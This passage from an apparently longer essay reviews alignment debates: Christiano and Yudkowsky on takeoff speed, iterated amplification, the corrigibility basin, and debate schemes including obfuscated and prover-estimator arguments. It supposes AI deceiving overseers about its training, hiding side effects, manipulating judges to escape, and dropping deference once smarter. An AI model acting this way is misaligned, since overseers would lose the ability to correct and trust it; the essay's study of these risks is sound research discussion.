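Reactor physics partly supports both men. If engineers feed neutrons into a pile whose multiplication factor, k, is below 1, its total output settles at 1/(1 − k) times the input. That is twice the input when k is 0.5, 10 times at 0.9, and 100 times at 0.99. If human researchers are like the outside source of neutrons, AI that couldn't yet sustain its own improvement would already be multiplying their work, and people would see the explosion coming. But the length of the warning depends on how quickly k rises, and Christiano had no argument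 ruling out a rise from 0.5 to 1 in a few weeks.

Christiano described one case in which the warning would fail. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day became willing.

### Safety work under either kind of takeoff

Christiano wrote that if takeoff is slow, people will see well in advance that AI will transform the world. Researchers will have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers will have time to understand AI and respond to it. But all this will happen within a few years, in a world that is changing very quickly, and without preparation "we could easily drop the ball."

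One reader thought a slow takeoff might be worse. In a fast takeoff, the first safe AI faces only human opponents and only has to be capable enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. In a slow one, it may have to compete with several dangerous AIs already in use, while staying safe itself.

Christiano agreed that neither scenario was strictly easier. Some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast, but he didn't expect either kind to work well in the real world, which will be messier than both scenarios. He also didn't think it would help to prepare one plan for each simple scenario, which he compared to overfitting, or matching a model too closely to the cases at hand. He had more hope for a plan that works across several simple scenarios.

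Another commenter suggested measuring time in economic doublings as well as in years, and Christiano agreed that the distinction was useful. If a team needs a year to test a safety method, the test takes a quarter of a doubling when the economy doubles every four years, and a whole doubling when it doubles every year. The same test therefore leaves the team much further behind its rivals as takeoff goes on.

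Christiano doesn't mention amplification in the essay, although it had been his main research project for two years and both lines of work use the idea of universality. He also doesn't give a slow takeoff as a reason for training AI in one way rather than another, or say that any of his designs depend on it. If anything, his advice in the comment thread counts against relying on the forecast, since a training scheme that worked only in a slow takeoff would be the kind of plan he was warning people about.

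### Christiano's revised odds

Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance when he wrote the essay. Scott Alexander reported a similar figure, about one in three, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano later raised his own estimate to between 40% and 50%.

He explained the change with a simple model. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. When the two are equal, at 100 each, the total is 200. A year later AI produces 300 and the total is 400, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before the two were equal, AI produced about 1, so the total was 101. Over those four years the total almost doubled, from 101 to 200, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling.

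Other growth rates give clearer results. The table keeps human output fixed at 100.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Kind of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200 | 2.9 times | slow |
| 3 | 100 | 2.0 times | borderline |
| 4 | 50 | 1.5 times | fast |

Christiano thought AI output was already more than tripling each year, which would make takeoff fast in this model. But he expected several things to slow it down. People and AI working together usually produce more than they would separately, so AI has a large economic effect before it can replace anyone. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one such effect, AI's relative weakness at long tasks, would by itself make takeoff clearly slow. The person he was answering thought people would add too little to AI's work for the effect to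 matter.

Almost all of his increased probability for a fast takeoff was now on borderline worlds, where whether the takeoff counted as fast might depend on how accountants valued AI research. He had not adopted Yudkowsky's view. His probability for the stranger kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined, with sudden leaps, had fallen from 10–20% to below 10%.

### What output can miss

Daniel Kokotajlo objected to using economic output as the measure in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come before world output accelerates at all.

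To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, test them and build factories. A single very smart AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would do nothing for economic growth, but it might be enough to guide a political faction to power. An AI whose safety training has failed might not even need to seize power, because it could persuade the authorities that the training worked and that people who ask for more safeguards are paranoid. Superpowers could also keep their best AI secret and out of the economy.

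Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, while world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. One reader replied that Britain's population grew by an average of 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% from 1500 to 1700. That was already very fast by earlier standards, so someone watching the leading country could have noticed something unusual in time. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought. His main point still holds, because a takeover and an economic boom need different abilities and take different amounts of time.

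Yudkowsky also objected that regulation, more than a lack of cleverness, held back growth in areas such as medicine and housing. If designing a vaccine takes a day and getting permission to sell it takes years, an AI that designs one in an hour barely affects output. Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, among other things, and he doubted that every country would forbid such improvements.

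A later report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy avoids some of these problems by measuring what AI can do. Davidson asked how much time would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. On this measure, a takeoff could be over before companies had adopted any of the AI. The measure is better suited to questions about supervision, because overseers must deal with what a system can do, whether or not anyone has bought it.

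### The pace of progress in 2025 and 2026

World output grew by about 3% in 2025, and no large economy came close in 2025 or 2026 to the roughly 19% annual growth that a four-year doubling requires. The doubling has not visibly begun. That matters a great deal if Christiano's recent forecasts are right, though it would matter little if powerful AI were decades away.

In November 2026, Christiano estimated perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. If world output grows by 3% a year for the three years to late 2026, it would have to grow by another 83% in the following year to complete a four-year doubling by late 2027. A superintelligence that arrived by then and quickly doubled the world economy would almost certainly make this a fast takeoff by his criterion. But if the time needed to build mines, factories and power stations held growth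 back for several more years, the same superintelligence could produce a slow takeoff. Whether the takeoff counted as fast or slow would then depend on how quickly people and machines can build things, and AI would already have passed every level of ability that an overseer might worry about.

AI revenue is a more sensitive measure than total output. In 2023 Christiano estimated that large general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year and $10 billion within two or three more. He imagined someone who expects a fast takeoff and thinks that AI's yearly revenue just before it could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Reaching $1 billion without a takeoff rules out two of the steps and leaves two-thirds of the probability, so the evidence favours a slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion the factor would be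 3.

One critic said that people who expected a fast takeoff didn't have to accept that range. Weak AI would obviously earn at least $1 billion, the critic argued, because the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year. The critic added that the theory of fast takeoff makes no prediction about such revenue, just as the conservation of energy makes no prediction about the half-life of tritium. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff does predict that weaker AI won't transform the world first, and should say where its revenue will stop rising.

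His revenue forecast was about right, since OpenAI alone took in more than $10 billion in 2025. The critic is right that this is weak evidence, because both sides could have expected it. Revenue in the trillions would be much harder to reconcile with a fast takeoff, and by 2026 AI revenue was still far short of that.

Christiano did worse on coding tools. In 2021 he guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, would be worth less than $10 million a year at first and double in value every year, which gives at most $320 million by 2026. Coding tools were earning billions by the end of 2025. He greatly underestimated the growth rate, but no single release took the tools from worthless to world-changing. Over several years of steadily better versions, AI went from barely useful programming help to finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day. On LessWrong, one participant who would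 bet two to one against a slow takeoff admitted being mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been.

AI's share of AI research is more central to the dispute. At the leading companies, AI now writes most of the code and does a growing part of the research, as Christiano expected it to do before any takeover. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought AI doing all AI research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world. But AI can do a large share of the work without greatly speeding up research. If coding takes up 30% of a project's time and AI reduces that to zero, the project still takes 70% as long as before, so research moves only about 1.4 times as fast. Christiano's own marker was AI that doubles the entire field's productivity after allowing for every bottleneck, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how close the field is to that.

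The evidence supports Christiano on how AI's abilities have grown up to now, but the flat economy and the shorter forecasts make his four-year doubling less likely. It can't yet show what happens once AI does nearly all the research, which is when Yudkowsky expected the break. They looked for a bet that might settle the matter earlier. Yudkowsky agreed that if AI clearly caused 10% growth in world output in a single year, it would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. Neither could find an equally clear observation that would support Yudkowsky's view before the end of the world.

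## Yudkowsky's 2018 challenge to amplification and Christiano's replies

On 16 March 2018, three weeks after "Takeoff speeds" appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote his objections to iterated amplification. MIRI published them in May as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's comments inserted between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticising his own misunderstanding of the scheme. Christiano replied that the difficulties were all legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, but he didn't see why overcoming them should be about as hard as solving alignment from scratch.

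### The scheme in early 2018

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had just summarised the scheme, and habryka (2018) recommended the summary to LessWrong readers on 5 March in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*. Cotra started from a trade-off between safety and ability. A developer can train a learner broadly, by rewarding it for how things turn out, but the learner may then find strategies that no person would think of, including harmful ones. The developer can instead train it narrowly, by having it copy an expert or by scoring each small choice on whether it looks reasonable. Narrow training is safer but keeps the learner near human level. Iterated amplification uses only narrow training, and gains extra ability by having many copies of the learner work together.

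In Cotra's example, a person H trains a personal assistant, A[0], to do the job as H would. H then has one copy find a time for the client's team meetings, another order lunch and a third balance the budget, and combines their work. This larger system trains the next assistant, A[1]. In her notation, the whole loop is

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)).

Cotra described Distill and Amplify as placeholders for procedures that nobody had fully worked out. Distill has to produce a fast learner without giving it new, harmful aims, and Amplify has to combine copies without creating such aims. At least some people must also be above the universality threshold.

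One reader pointed out that the account covers two designs. In one, each learner imitates the amplified system. If A[0] does nothing and H always works with two copies of the latest learner, A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten rounds. The reader thought this design was safe and the other, in which each learner tries to get a high score from the amplified system, was unsafe. Much of the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano concerns this distinction.

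### Can a group do what none of its members understands?

Yudkowsky began with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules so well that the room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese. Yudkowsky granted that the room understands Chinese although the man doesn't. But that means the man can't use the room's understanding to order the food he likes. In the same way, Yudkowsky argued, good people who carry out the steps of a program they don't understand can't make the program good.

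Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. He didn't think any everyday metaphor could explain the method well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. If workers arrived knowing only arithmetic, could learn algebra by evening, and were then replaced by fresh copies, he expected them to succeed only by acting as the parts of a machine that runs an AI whose goals none of them could check.

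Christiano replied that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned." He thought systems go wrong because something inside them selects for the wrong results. His plan was to start with weak agents free of such selection, combine them without introducing any, and repeat.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives an example of how combining agents' work can fail. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents suggests increasing the number of views, and another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, triples the number by counting each view three times. Nobody in the example means any harm, so good intentions aren't enough. The agents also need to know enough about the purpose of their task to notice when they are defeating it.

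How much each person can know depends on how long they have to work. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could plausibly match one scientist working for a year, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week. In a week, a newcomer can absorb what earlier people found and add something. Another reader suspected that on the most interesting problems, a newcomer would spend even a full week catching up.

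As with the relativity textbook, Christiano proposed spreading the knowledge across the group. A flash of insight is harder to split, but the group could instead search through many candidate ideas, provided it could recognise a good one. He acknowledged that a powerful search might also turn up an idea that fools the people judging it. He hoped the judging process could be much larger than the search, and therefore hard to fool. The second reader complained that this only moved the alignment problem into the rules for combining people's work, where it looked just as hard.

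A third reader made a better case for Christiano, arguing that companies regularly do things no employee could do alone, and usually stay roughly on course because the executives have a fair idea of the whole plan. This shows that a group doesn't need a member who understands every detail, but it helps less with Yudkowsky's example, in which nobody at any level knows calculus.

Christiano proposed settling the matter by experiment. He thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break down a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation, and he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked two years later whether they had appeared, Christiano said they hadn't. He was happy with the progress on some easier physics questions, but it had been much slower than he'd hoped. This is only mild evidence for Yudkowsky, because slow progress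 on easy cases could also reflect how few people were working on them.

### Imitation that is almost right

Yudkowsky was excited about amplification because of the idea of imitating people exactly. An exact copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as the original, but an AI that merely tries to win that person's approval isn't, because of what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem.

Suppose a developer wants an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. The developer can easily test whether the program solves them, and reward the AI if it does so in few moves. Testing that the program does nothing else is much harder. Yudkowsky imagined one that also manipulates the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. A careful team has to solve this new problem before training its AI, but a careless team can skip it and train on the easy test. He guessed that difficulties like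 this would together add about two years to a safe project.

Exact imitation would avoid the problem, but Yudkowsky thought it was harder than outperforming people. A program would need more than the skill to beat the nineteenth-century Go master Shuusaku to play so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate people perfectly would therefore probably be superintelligent already, and its developers would need some other way to trust it.

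Yudkowsky argued that the safety of an inexact copy of a human depends on how it differs from the original. He would have been fairly comfortable with an AI exactly like Christiano but with an IQ five points lower. But if the developer knows only that people can't tell the AI from a human, the AI could be doing anything that people can't detect.

Language models have since weakened one part of this argument. They learned to write convincingly like people well before they could outperform people at most tasks, so useful imitation didn't require superintelligence. But Yudkowsky trusted this kind of imitation least, because it only has to look right to a human reader.

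Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. He had two other defences. First, a smarter overseer with some access to the learner's thinking would look for hidden side effects. Second, developers would search for situations in which the learner might behave badly, try to prove that it wouldn't, or understand its inner workings well enough to see why not. He thought both would be hard to achieve but saw no reason yet for great pessimism. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible.

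This reply answers the objection to imitation, but it means that Christiano was not counting on the feature Yudkowsky found most promising. He was counting instead on a replacement that included informed oversight, which had been an open problem since ALBA.

### No setting that meets every demand

Overall, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano could answer each objection separately by adjusting the scheme, but each adjustment strengthened some other objection. Yudkowsky couldn't find one set of choices that answered them all.

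| Choice | Trouble if it is high | Trouble if it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the imitation | the imitating AI must already be superintelligent | harmful side effects can slip in |
| Time each imitated person works | people can't supply enough training examples | nobody sees the whole problem |
| Intelligence of the imitated people | the AI that imitates them is itself dangerous | the group may never manage difficult research |
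| Number of AIs that check one another | the computing cost is enormous | all of them may be untrustworthy |

The last row comes from an idea Christiano had suggested in conversation. A developer trains a million AIs to predict what a person would do, in the hope that at least one is honest. Wherever their predictions differ, the developer asks a real person and discards the predictors that were wrong.

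Yudkowsky estimated how many times the developer would have to check the predictors against a real person. Suppose the amplified system sends a quadrillion messages, and an attacker could exploit any of a billion of them. A dishonest predictor can give each of those billion a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, which produces about 1,000 harmful messages. To do so, it has to make the honest messages very slightly less likely, so each check multiplies its odds, relative to an honest predictor, by 0.999999. It takes a million checks to cut the odds by a factor of e (about 2.7), and seven million to cut them by a factor of about 1,100. Since some of the million predictors will get lucky, he put the total at 14 million checks. Each check takes a person a day, so the total would be about 38,000 years of human work. He wasn't sure that this would deal with more than one bad predictor.

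Christiano thought better mathematics could probably reduce the number of checks to a small constant for each bad predictor. He had become pessimistic about this method anyway, and now preferred verification and tools for seeing inside a model. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one was almost certainly fatal.

Yudkowsky ended by listing what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in the scheme. Developers would need AI that could produce imitations as accurate as the scheme requires, and they would need it before some other AI ended the world. These imitations would have to stay good, both individually and after further rounds of amplification and imitation. Together they would have to be capable of a "pivotal act", an action large enough to remove the danger from everyone else's AI. Developers would also need a way to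 get faithful imitations out of AIs they couldn't trust, using perhaps 100 reliable people and slowing the AI down by a factor closer to 20 than to a million.

Christiano didn't offer a set of choices that met the requirements on this list. He dropped exact imitation and the million predictors, which removed two ways the scheme could fail, but the methods he preferred didn't exist yet. He said nobody was claiming to have finished. Yudkowsky agreed that being unfinished was normal for alignment research, and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

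### The basin of corrigibility

Every objection so far would be less serious if a slightly flawed system helped people fix its flaws. Christiano had argued in *Corrigibility* (June 2017) that some systems would. He called an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built it correctly, keeps them informed, and leaves them in control.

He thought such behaviour would be fairly easy to learn. An AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences will switch off when the overseer presses the off button, because that is what the overseer wants. It doesn't need a detailed understanding of human values to guess that people dislike being lied to.

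Christiano's more ambitious claim was that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction". If an AI with a distorted copy of human values builds a successor that shares its values, it passes on the distortion. A corrigible AI instead tries to give its successor the overseer's preferences and allows for errors in its own picture of them, so it will try to make the successor's picture more accurate. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, rather than along a balance beam, as he thought pessimists imagined.

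A made-up example shows why this would make small training steps valuable. Suppose each round of training adds 2 points of error, and people then use the system's help to remove a quarter of the total. The error never rises above 8, whereas without the corrections it would reach 100 after fifty rounds. If a system stops cooperating when it has more than 10 points of error, a developer who takes small steps never reaches that limit. A step five times as large might add 10 points at once, which would bring a system that already had 6 to 16, well outside the basin.

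As with ALBA's throttle, this works at any pace of progress outside the laboratory, provided that the overseers have time to make the corrections.

Christiano acknowledged that the basin would give no protection against a sudden failure. An AI that learns to be corrigible may still behave differently in circumstances unlike its training, so he wanted separate work on reliability. The basin deals with values that drift a little in each round, but the rare errors that multiply along ALBA's chain could push a system out of it in a single step.

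An AI could also be helpful for the wrong reason. Christiano warned that if an AI allows corrections only because it currently wants the same things as its overseer, a slight difference in values could turn the two into adversaries. People developing such an AI in small steps would then see a series of well-behaved systems and get no warning. An AI is in the basin only if it cares about being corrected, and its behaviour may not show whether it does.

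Yudkowsky doubted that the basin extended to high intelligence. In a later exchange with Christiano, he gave the example of a superintelligence that firmly believes 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17). He thought such a mind may be possible, but as it improved its own thinking, nearly everything else it knew would count against the belief. He thought deference to people was similarly unnatural for a mind, and that an AI that deferred when it was about as intelligent as an average person might stop once it understood its own reasoning well enough to rewrite it. He also distrusted building up to high intelligence in small steps. He compared this to voters choosing representatives slightly wiser than themselves, who choose slightly wiser ones in turn, and saw no reason to expect an honest government at the top.

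Christiano had a partial answer to this in *Corrigibility*. He expected deference to be built into the way the AI reasons, rather than being a principle it might one day reconsider, because people would have supervised the individual steps of its reasoning during training. That is a reason to hope that deference would survive, but he had not demonstrated that it would. When Armstrong (2018) questioned the concept in *The limits of corrigibility* that April, Christiano conceded that nobody had defined it precisely or had a training method they believed would ensure it.

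Some researchers agree with Christiano that there is a basin of attraction around corrigibility but don't accept his way of reaching it. Max Harms, whose proposal Robert Wiblin covers in an interview, thinks that a near miss on corrigibility might be safe, because a nearly corrigible AI may help people make it fully corrigible. But he would make corrigibility the AI's only goal, since any other goal gives it a reason to resist being changed.

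### How much of this is about takeoff speed?

Christiano thought the disagreement was "almost entirely technical", meaning it wasn't about what governments might agree to. It also had little to do with takeoff. The Chinese Room, Rubik's Cube and prime number arguments all concern what happens when people combine or train agents, and none has a premise about the world economy or how far one laboratory is ahead of the others.

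Takeoff does matter to a few of the arguments, including the argument from evolution, which Yudkowsky often used. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet it produced people who care about hundreds of other things. In the comments beneath Yudkowsky's post, Christiano objected that this argument tends to assume a huge gap in intelligence between the AI and whatever oversees its training. He said that before developers have an extremely intelligent AI, they will have, or could train, a somewhat less intelligent one that could act as the overseer.

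The words in brackets matter because, if developers can train the weaker AI on purpose, they need only small training steps. The reply then holds even in a fast takeoff, as long as their method can produce the intermediate systems.

The more serious link to takeoff speed is the time available for research. Yudkowsky didn't expect such an elaborate scheme to work after only six months of extra effort. Christiano answered that it didn't have to work the first time, because researchers could run many experiments in advance on smaller systems whose failures wouldn't be catastrophic. This answer is less convincing the faster takeoff is, because it requires years in which somebody has weaker systems that are good enough to learn from, though those systems don't strictly have to be in wide use.

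How much a project can slow down for safety also depends on how close its competitors are. Yudkowsky could imagine a careful project being 20 times slower than its rivals, while Christiano thought a project ten times slower was nearly hopeless. Christiano's limit was stricter because he insisted on competitive methods. The demand for a pivotal act fits a world in which one project gets far ahead. Zhu's FAQ describes a different use for aligned systems, in which two rival countries each use one to negotiate a treaty.

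If AI progress were perfectly gradual, with thirty years of slightly better systems and no sudden leads, Yudkowsky would have much less reason to worry that another AI would end the world before anyone could build good imitations, or to doubt that a complicated scheme could be made to work in a hurry. Researchers would have time to find more efficient methods than a million predictors.

Yudkowsky's objection about combining agents would stand even if takeoff were gradual, because people who don't understand calculus still couldn't judge what a calculation is for. An imperfect imitation could still hide things from whoever checks it, and a developer would still need some reason to trust the AI that does the imitating. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in his *Alignment Newsletter*, was most worried about whether groups of agents could become capable enough and about the dangers of inexact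 imitation, neither of which depends on the speed of takeoff.

The same is true of whether the basin exists. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, MIRI's strong confidence that alignment is difficult comes from technical intuitions formed in its corrigibility research. By 2019, AI Impacts was describing a disagreement over whether verification, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make a model fail) could make a system pursue what its developers intended. Christiano was optimistic and MIRI was pessimistic.

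A gradual takeoff would let people find out earlier who was right, but only about failures they can see. A company could sell Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube program for ten years, improve it every month and receive no complaints, even if the program was transmitting the whole time.

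## AI safety via debate, May 2018

In iterated amplification, the overseer has to become more capable as the learner does. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a scheme in which the overseer can remain an ordinary person. They had found it while trying to understand amplification better, and they published it in the same month that MIRI published Yudkowsky's objections to amplification.

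### The game

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each gives an answer. Nobody assigns them sides, and they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks as the winner whichever gave the most useful true information. Alice and Bob can be copies of a single system, which learns by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. After training, users can ask a question and take the answer without holding a debate.

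The method depends on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis to test, since it could be true for some judges and questions but not others.

"AI safety via debate" includes the example of counting prime numbers, and a small version shows how debate exposes a false answer. There are six primes between 1 and 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says there are seven. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks she got wrong. They repeat this until only one number is left.

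| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 9 is 3 × 3. Alice could have put her error elsewhere, but if two halves add up to a false total, at least one must be false. A debate about the first billion numbers would take about 30 halvings. Bob's job is much harder than the judge's, because at every step he has to know which half is wrong.

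### Handwritten digits

The language models of 2018 couldn't argue well enough to test debate, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They gave the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for greater ability.

The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six bright pixels chosen at random. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels until the judge had seen four or six. In the main version, the liar had to name its digit in advance, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

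| Pixels the judge sees | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy after debate, liar can change its story | Accuracy after debate, liar names its digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Because choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, the experiment counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine wrong digits fooled the judge. The most successful lies were 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was because the players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player couldn't reveal a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

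The results show that honesty has an advantage when both sides play almost perfectly, but not that training would lead to such play. These debaters weren't trained, and chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. Every pixel they revealed was also accurate, whereas a debater who uses words can make false statements. In a second game, two people argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and a judge who couldn't see it had to decide. The players could say anything but could each reveal only one pixel. The honest player usually won, though OpenAI's staff played it only informally.

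### Which gap has to be small?

Alice and Bob have to be about equally capable, because otherwise Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Irving and colleagues thought this was easy to arrange by having the same network play both sides. The two then stay equal however fast the network improves.

In theory, the judge can be far less capable than the debaters. Irving and colleagues compared the judge to a program limited to fairly quick calculations. Such a judge can settle problems in the complexity class NP by checking proposed answers directly. With two perfect debaters, it can settle every problem in the broader class PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in very long games. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so it sets no limit on how far their abilities can exceed the judge's.

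ALBA does not allow this. In the earlier example, a learner jumped from 150 to 300, and its overseer, at 160, had no basis for judging it. In a debate, a learner at 300 would face an opponent at 300, and the judge would need only enough ability to settle the last small step.

Irving and colleagues thought that if judges are good enough, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do, but they didn't know whether people are good enough. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a judge may reject a sound argument because they wrongly reject one of its premises.

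Yudkowsky's worry about people who work with mathematics they don't understand also applies to debate. Suppose Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long first goes wrong at a particular lemma. The debaters narrow their dispute until they agree that the "free functor" is a "left adjoint" and that left adjoints are unique, but disagree about whether the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know these terms can still check whether the third claim follows from the first two. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and wondered whether a debater could slip in a step that only looked logical.

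### Amplification and stronger systems

Amplification relies on a person, or a model of that person, to break a question into useful parts. In debate, the opponent looks for the part that exposes an error, so the method can work even when finding that part takes superhuman skill. Suppose someone wants the best of 1,024 holiday destinations and can compare any two. Amplification needs something like a knockout tournament with ten rounds. In a debate, Alice names one destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Irving and colleagues noted that amplification would gain the same advantage if developers trained its question-asking system to expose errors in the answers.

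Irving, Christiano and Amodei expected alignment to get harder as systems became more capable. One danger was that a strong system might manipulate the judge into doing something harmful. Short statements would make this more difficult, and the opposing debater could win by pointing out the attempt. They also hoped that people might notice the first successful manipulations, for example if whoever spoke first began to win every time. That hope depends on training in small steps, so that the system becomes good enough at manipulation to win debates before it becomes good enough to escape. They conceded that it fails if the first successful manipulation frees the AI.

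Irving and colleagues wanted debate tested extensively before anyone trusted it, but they didn't plan to wait for weaker AI systems to reveal its problems. They suggested that human experts could stand in for powerful AI, debating in front of people who had less time or knew less about the subject. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *AI safety via debate* (2018), said debate might help even with weaker systems that people could supervise directly, by reducing the number of examples people needed to teach a system what they wanted.

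Irving and colleagues never gave gradual progress in the world as a reason for any part of the design. The game doesn't implicitly depend on it either, because a laboratory that suddenly had a system far ahead of all others could copy that system to create an equally strong opponent. The pace of outside progress could still affect whether a laboratory is willing to use debate, which takes more computing power than training a system to answer directly. Irving and colleagues thought people could wait for a safer system and still get most of the value of strong AI "as long as the delay is acceptable", but a laboratory with close rivals can accept less delay.

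### Errors that neither debater can find

Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he can tell which half is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when Bob can't tell which half is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who had passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and they changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later claim it had meant whatever was convenient. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. But Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments.

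Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose Alice claims it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows she is wrong, but not which half of her argument is wrong. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor. Because he has to guess, the debate will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor, where Alice's claim is true.

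A judge might learn to distrust that particular argument. In the physics debates, however, Barnes and Christiano couldn't find a reliable way to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, which could also be long and depend on every step. They described how to build an obfuscated argument in formal logic. A debater splits a false claim into two statements, exactly one of which is false, so that neither side can tell which, then splits each of those the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and only one is false, so checking one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

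Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify arguments far too large for anyone to write out. They now thought people could trust debate only when an argument was small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believed many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument. The problem also limits iterated amplification, because the learner may receive subquestions it can't answer, and people can't always tell a bad set of subquestions from a good one without examining the whole tree.

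This makes the gap between debater and judge matter again. An expert may know an answer through concepts that took years to learn. To convince a layperson, the expert has to replace each concept with many simpler steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty for AI: an AI's reasoning may be short even when the version a person could judge is too long to produce. A larger gap may mean a longer argument, with more places to hide an error. The 2018 proof avoided this difficulty by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, so that Bob could always find the flaw.

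The problem can arise whether AI gets ahead of people suddenly or gradually, but a gradual takeoff might make it milder because people would have time to learn some of the new concepts from weaker systems.

### A debater who can say "probably"

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If she is right about the direction, she earns more the further off Bob was. Human judgement settles the last round.

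Suppose Alice's argument rests on ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while denying that all ten are true. If Alice picks a claim at random, it will probably be true, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides her error in the same way again, he will be off by about 1 point in the next round, so she gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw she can't find.

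Some honest arguments also lose under the new rules. To win, Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one where small doubts about the parts create only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance that the claim is wrong. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could overturn it completely.

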